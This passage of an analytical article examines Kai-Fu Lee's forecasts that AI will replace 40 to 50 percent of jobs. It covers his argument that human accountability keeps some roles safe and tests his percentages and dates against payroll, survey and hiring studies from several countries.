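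Even so, agents that work on a posed problem for 88 hours have to choose which intermediate results to attempt and which approaches to abandon. There is a dispute over how much of this choosing OpenAI's agents did unaided. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people chose the promising direction as well as the problem.

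The more important difference may be how long it takes to discover a bad choice. A proof checker rejects a faulty step at once, but a company can spend years finding out whether people want its phone. This delay is an obstacle for AI, though not obviously a permanent one, and Lee expects it to shrink. In the People's Daily article, he looked forward to ordinary people having AI run simulations and small trials of their ideas. Each trial would produce some of the data that AI is supposed to need, and lack, for invention.

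Lee was already less protective of science than in 2018, when he counted scientific research among his ten safe jobs. In July 2026 he told students at an AI training camp that AI's most important task over the next 20 years would be to understand the laws of nature and take part in scientific discovery. "Take part" leaves room for scientists who choose the questions, but less for the many who spend their careers answering questions someone else chose.

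### Answering for results

Lee's newest reason for calling some jobs safe is accountability, which doesn't depend on how clever AI is. In his December 2026 interview with Fortune, he said that AI "can't take accountability", then asked, "What are you going to do? Unplug the machine or remove the software?" Ganglani reported that Lee wants a person behind every consequential task, who directs the AI workers and answers to management, the board and shareholders. Lee called this the most important job category in a company.

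Lee made an earlier version of this argument in his New York talk, where he expected a human to remain the author of whatever AI drafted. The argument also explains how he can put strategy among the work most at risk and still expect companies to have executives. In the company he describes in People's Daily, AI makes recommendations after working through product design, investment and strategy, but a human makes the final decision.

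Lee calls the people who carry this responsibility "directly responsible individuals". Each is responsible for a business target, works across departments and directs a group of AI workers. He estimated that they might make up 70 to 80 percent of the core staff of a new start-up, which would have no surplus middle management. He says large traditional companies should start by promoting their best middle managers into the role.

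At a start-up with ten core staff, that percentage amounts to only seven or eight people, so it would take at least 125 such start-ups to give 1,000 displaced workers a job of this kind. Lee also told Fortune that a company could add 10,000 AI workers. That would create 100 accountable jobs if each person directed 100 AI workers, but only ten if each directed 1,000. He has not said which ratio he expects, though a company that wants to save money will prefer the second.

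Lee answers that there will be far more companies. He wrote that people may carry out less than 1 percent of their ideas because they lack the time, and that a top innovator who could once reshape a few industries might use AI to start dozens or hundreds of businesses. Opportunities for people could then multiply even if AI did 80 percent of the work. This is possible, but all those businesses would need customers, and he doesn't estimate how many people each would employ. He conceded that there was some reason to worry that the largest gains would go to people who have ideas and can direct AI.

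People can only answer for work they can judge. Lee credits each AI worker with an IQ of 300, and nobody could check what hundreds of them produce in a day. Some of these jobs might amount to taking the blame for decisions the person in charge had no real chance to review. Companies could also accept liability themselves and insure against it, as they do for other machines, though a board would probably still want someone it could dismiss.

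Li Ning, who studies organizations at Tsinghua University, partly supports Lee. In a November 2026 interview on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Li said that companies built around AI will divide work into generating and verifying, and that people's value will shift toward judgment and setting standards. He also pointed out that traditional organizations depend on interns growing into experienced staff. Lee wants his responsible individuals to know the business well, but most people learn a business by doing the junior work he expects AI to take. In 2018, he similarly called top lawyers safe and junior lawyers replaceable without explaining how anyone would become a top lawyer.

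Lee also has a commercial interest in this job. By November 2026, when Xinhua interviewed him under a headline about the need for people who can "manage AI", he had moved 01.AI's headquarters to Hangzhou and shifted its business toward helping traditional companies reorganize around AI. Executives are more likely to pay for that reorganization if it gives their best people an important new role.

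## Lee's percentages and dates set against the job market

Lee has attached percentages and dates to his warnings since 2017, and since ChatGPT's release he has twice judged them accurate or too cautious. He made the best-known prediction in a January 2019 interview with the CBS program 60 Minutes. Reisinger (2019), in *A.I. Expert Says Automation Could Replace 40% of Jobs in 15 Years*, reported Lee's prediction that robots would replace 40 percent of the world's jobs.

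| Date | Share | Horizon | What Lee claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | 50% of jobs | 10 years, to 2027 | AI will automate jobs that people hold today |
| 2018 | 40 to 50% of US jobs | 15 years, to 2033 | AI will be able to "technically" replace them |
| January 2019 | 40% of the world's jobs | 15 years, to 2034 | Automation will replace them, with driving jobs hit "more in the 15-25 year time frame" |
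| March 2024 | 50% of jobs | To 2027 | The 2017 forecast is "uncannily accurate" |
| December 2026 | More than 40% | None given | 40% "would be a very conservative estimate" |

Lee's forecast grew more cautious between 2017 and 2019, as he lowered the share of jobs and extended the horizon by five years. In March 2024 he returned to his boldest forecast. Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, asked whether the 2017 forecast still held with three years to go. Ma quoted him as replying that people had once criticized him for being too aggressive, but that since generative AI arrived "everybody's on the bandwagon". His reply is evidence about opinion, since he cited no count of jobs.

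Lee's two later comments on his predictions are hard to reconcile. If half of all jobs really were going to disappear by 2027, then a forecast of 40 percent by 2034 was already far too low in 2024. Yet in December 2026 he presented the 40 percent figure as one that recent progress had made too low. In the headline on Ganglani's article, AI takes "far more" than 40 percent of jobs, but Lee is quoted as saying only that it would be "a larger number than that".

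Reisinger took the remark about drivers to mean that they could be the workers most affected. Lee more likely meant that most drivers would lose their jobs after 2034, and so after the first 40 percent.

### Replaceable jobs and lost jobs

Lee's 2018 book is about which jobs AI could technically do, while his remarks to journalists are mostly about the actual loss of jobs.

The confusion goes back to the source of the number. Quartz reported that Lee extrapolated his 2017 forecast from a 2013 Oxford study, evidently *The Future of Employment* by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. With help from machine-learning researchers, Frey and Osborne judged by hand whether computers could do each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those judgments, applied it to 702 occupations, and found that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk. They thought computers might be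 capable of this work in "perhaps a decade or two", but they did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually be lost.

Lee rounded the share up, took the early end of the range and counted it from 2017. In Quartz's paraphrase, he also changed "could" to "will". He restored the distinction between the two in the book, though he still expected the disruption to be "very real, very large, and coming soon", according to Sinovation Ventures. He dropped the distinction again on television a few months later.

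### What 2027 and 2034 would require

If the 2017 forecast is a claim about capability, machines must be able to do half of all jobs by May 2027. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37 percent of US jobs entirely from home. Even if AI could do all of those, another 13 percent of jobs would have to come from work that must be done in person. Some of that work is on assembly lines or at checkouts, which Lee considers exposed. But he also expects open-ended manual work to resist automation for 5 to 10 years from August 2026, so his own view of robots makes it hard to reach 50 percent in time.

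The 2034 date is much easier to defend on this reading, because most of that 5-to-10-year period will have passed by then. It would still require robots to do a lot, because the 40 percent refers to the whole world, where about a quarter of workers farm and a far smaller share of people work at a computer than in America.

Displacement is harder to reconcile with either date. The United States has roughly 160 million workers, so losing half the jobs would mean losing about 80 million. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned from the polling firm YouGov in the summer of 2026. YouGov asked 1,250 American workers whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 3 percent said yes, which would be about 5 million people nationally. About 6 percent said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9 percent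 credited AI with a promotion.

Three percent in a little over three and a half years is less than one percentage point a year. To reach 40 percent by January 2034, the rate would have to rise to about five points a year, six times the rate so far. To reach 50 percent by May 2027, the other 47 points would have to come within nine months of the survey.

The survey probably misses some losses. People who never got hired can't report losing a job, and the loan officer in Lee's example, whose bank shrinks because customers have moved to an app, might not blame AI. But the survey would have to miss an enormous number of losses for the 2027 date to be right.

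The McKinsey Global Institute's projection, published in September 2026, is a better comparison for 2034. As Ganglani reported, it is that about 36 million US workers will be displaced by 2035 and about 41 million new jobs created. The displaced workers would be around 22 percent of today's workforce, a little over half of Lee's share, and a year later than his date. McKinsey expects about 11 million people to need a different line of work, and only one in seven of the displaced to have a smooth path to a new job. Lee could therefore be right that a great many people will be in trouble, even if his percentage is wrong.

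### How much of the work AI can do

AI's capabilities have changed far faster than employment has. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures the share in which the agent's work is judged at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported scores of 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for two other leading models.

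The index includes a good deal of design, architecture, animation and game development. In 2018 Lee put such work in the quadrant of his job chart where AI would be a tool for people, but these agents deliver the finished project.

The 41.3 percent score applies to self-contained digital projects, not to whole jobs. An employee also has to deal with colleagues, changes in the brief and past mistakes. A company that replaced its designers with the best of these agents would get substandard work on more than half of its projects, and would need someone who could tell which ones. This is one reason AI can take over many tasks without eliminating the job, a possibility that Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* also raises.

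Still, the score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. If it keeps rising at roughly that pace, Lee's 2017 forecast could be roughly right for work done at a computer, though not for all jobs.

### Fewer openings for the young

The largest body of evidence on actual jobs comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month, all at firms that used the payroll company ADP throughout January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a large language model could help automate.

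Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent. The sample includes only firms that survived, so it overstates national growth, but it is hard to find mass displacement in occupations that are still adding workers.

Among 22- to 25-year-olds, however, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. A year earlier the shortfall was 15 percent. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

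This gives some support to Lee's view that white-collar work goes before blue-collar work, since the exposed occupations are largely office ones. It fits less well with his account of how that happens. He has usually talked about companies replacing their existing routine workers, as in his story of the Chinese game company that cut 500 people in a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that exposed young workers were leaving or losing their jobs less often than before, and that the gap came from employers hiring fewer of them.

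The researchers also drew on records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to compare occupations. Young people's employment fell where AI mostly does the task, but not where it mostly helps a person do it. It also fell in occupations that rely on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in those that rely on knowledge picked up through practice. This pattern fits Lee's long-standing warning about work in which new cases resemble old ones. He has said much less about why a 24-year-old and a 45-year-old in the same occupation fare so differently.

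Researchers dispute how much of this AI caused. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that the diagnosis of an AI effect in an earlier version of the paper was flawed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now acknowledge that exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. They reply that the gap had closed to roughly its pre-pandemic level by November 2022 and has since widened well past that level, long after interest rates peaked.

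Education is a more difficult problem. In the sample that goes back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. When the researchers controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference halved to 9 points, and with further controls it was no longer statistically significant. A weak graduate job market could explain that. But office jobs tend to be graduate jobs, so controlling for education may also remove part of the effect Lee predicted. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers call their results descriptive patterns, not estimates of AI's effect.

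### Evidence from other countries

The Banque de France and a laboratory at the business school HEC Paris found much the same thing in different records, which cover hires and departures in more than 1,500 occupations from January 2019 to March 2026. According to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), permanent hiring of people aged 21 to 29 fell 28.3 percent after November 2022 in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 percent in the least exposed, a gap that shrinks with age.

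Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop in permanent hires in the exposed occupations at about 75,000 a year. It also reports that departures of young workers from these occupations fell by 23 percent, compared with 6 percent in the least exposed ones. Because fewer people left, there were fewer vacancies. Banque de France's own summary, *Generative AI*, adds that total employment at firms using AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

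The French study tests Lee's ideas more closely than the American one because its measure of exposure included physical presence and human interaction as well as what a language model can do. Those are two of the things Lee says protect a job. The result fits his prediction, though it can't show which of the two protected jobs.

AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* reports that in Sweden, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell 6.5 percent relative to less exposed occupations within the same employer. The researchers used register data on the entire workforce up to June 2025. Comparing jobs inside one company helps rule out the explanation that some companies were simply doing badly. The drop was especially clear in customer service, which Lee had called exposed since 2018, and in software development, which he had called safe.

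Other studies found little or no effect from AI. A Statistics Canada study in November 2026 found little evidence that AI was behind the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The news site Head Topics reported that hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that the job market was weak for young people generally.

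Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at US unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. They found no significant rise compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but did not change the conclusion. This does not directly contradict the payroll study, because a graduate who can't find programming work and takes a job in a shop counts as employed.

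Genre and Parpais of the Banque de France surveyed about 7,000 firms in early 2026 and found that two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI. They used it mainly in support functions, the departments Lee had named first in New York two years earlier. The firms expected a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years, well short of Lee's 40 percent.

### Translators, editors and designers

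There is less evidence on creative occupations. Translators, interpreters and journalists were among the most exposed in the French study, along with word-processing operators and managers who carry out economic, financial or commercial research. Lee's 2026 remarks on strategy also seem to threaten those managers. A language model produced the study's ratings, so they show which jobs AI could technically do, not how many translators have lost work.

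Chinese hiring figures come closer to showing displacement. In a November 2026 article on the business site Huxiu, the publisher CITIC Press cited a Caixin report based on data from recruitment platforms. Demand for editors, customer service staff and visual designers was lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before, while demand for people with language-model skills had clearly risen. The article gives no percentages, and a slow economy can also reduce job advertisements, which is how the Swedish researchers explained the overall fall in Sweden. If AI is responsible, though, it has reduced demand for editors and designers at about the same time as demand for customer service staff. Lee had expected AI to replace call-center staff first and to give designers a better tool.

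None of these figures separates original work from ordinary work, and Lee now exempts only original work. A fall in hiring among designers is therefore compatible with his claim that outstanding artists can carry on. Probably no employment statistic could refute that claim, because outstanding artists are too few to show up in one.

In 2013, Frey and Osborne named three obstacles to automation: creative intelligence, social intelligence, and the perception and dexterity that manual work requires. Lee judged jobs safe in 2018 on nearly the same three grounds. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), Frey and Osborne concluded that AI had weakened the first two obstacles. It could now produce much of the text and imagery they had once thought beyond it, and could replace people in many online conversations. They thought work that depends on meeting in person was still much better protected.

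Lee groups jobs by whether they involve trust. Frey and Osborne's distinction would instead divide care work, separating the nurse at the bedside from the counsellor on a video call, even though both jobs depend on trust. They also expected AI to help less skilled people produce acceptable creative work, so that competition would drive down pay, much as ride-hailing apps had let new drivers compete with experienced cabbies. If they are right, a translator could keep working for years while earning less and less, and neither Lee's percentages nor a count of jobs would show the lost income.

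### Lee's stake in the forecast

Lee earns his living from AI through Sinovation Ventures and 01.AI, and an executive who believes AI will soon do 40 percent of all jobs has a strong reason to hire 01.AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Chinese Boss Says AI Will Replace Over 40 Percent of All Jobs*, notes the wider criticism that American executives use such warnings to make their models seem more powerful, and presents Lee as a non-American executive issuing similar warnings.

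But people who sell AI don't all make the same forecast. Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that most of the industry depends on, and *People talk about AI reducing jobs — complete nonsense* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) quotes him dismissing the idea that AI reduces jobs. In June 2026, *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) described Microsoft's AI chief as the latest leader to walk back comments about automating white-collar work. A seller can gain by frightening customers into buying or by reassuring the public and politicians, so we can't tell which way a forecast is biased just from the forecaster's commercial interest in AI. Lee also wants governments to tax the wealth AI creates and give it to displaced workers, which would be an odd proposal if he were only trying to sell more AI.

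Researchers can check his percentages against payroll records and hiring figures, whatever his motives. His interests matter more for claims that outsiders can't check, most obviously his story about the unnamed game company. Even if that story is accurate, the company may have had other reasons for the cuts. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a study from the French Treasury, found that the first layoffs attributable to AI were mainly in finance and IT, and warned that employers sometimes blame AI for layoffs they wanted to make anyway.
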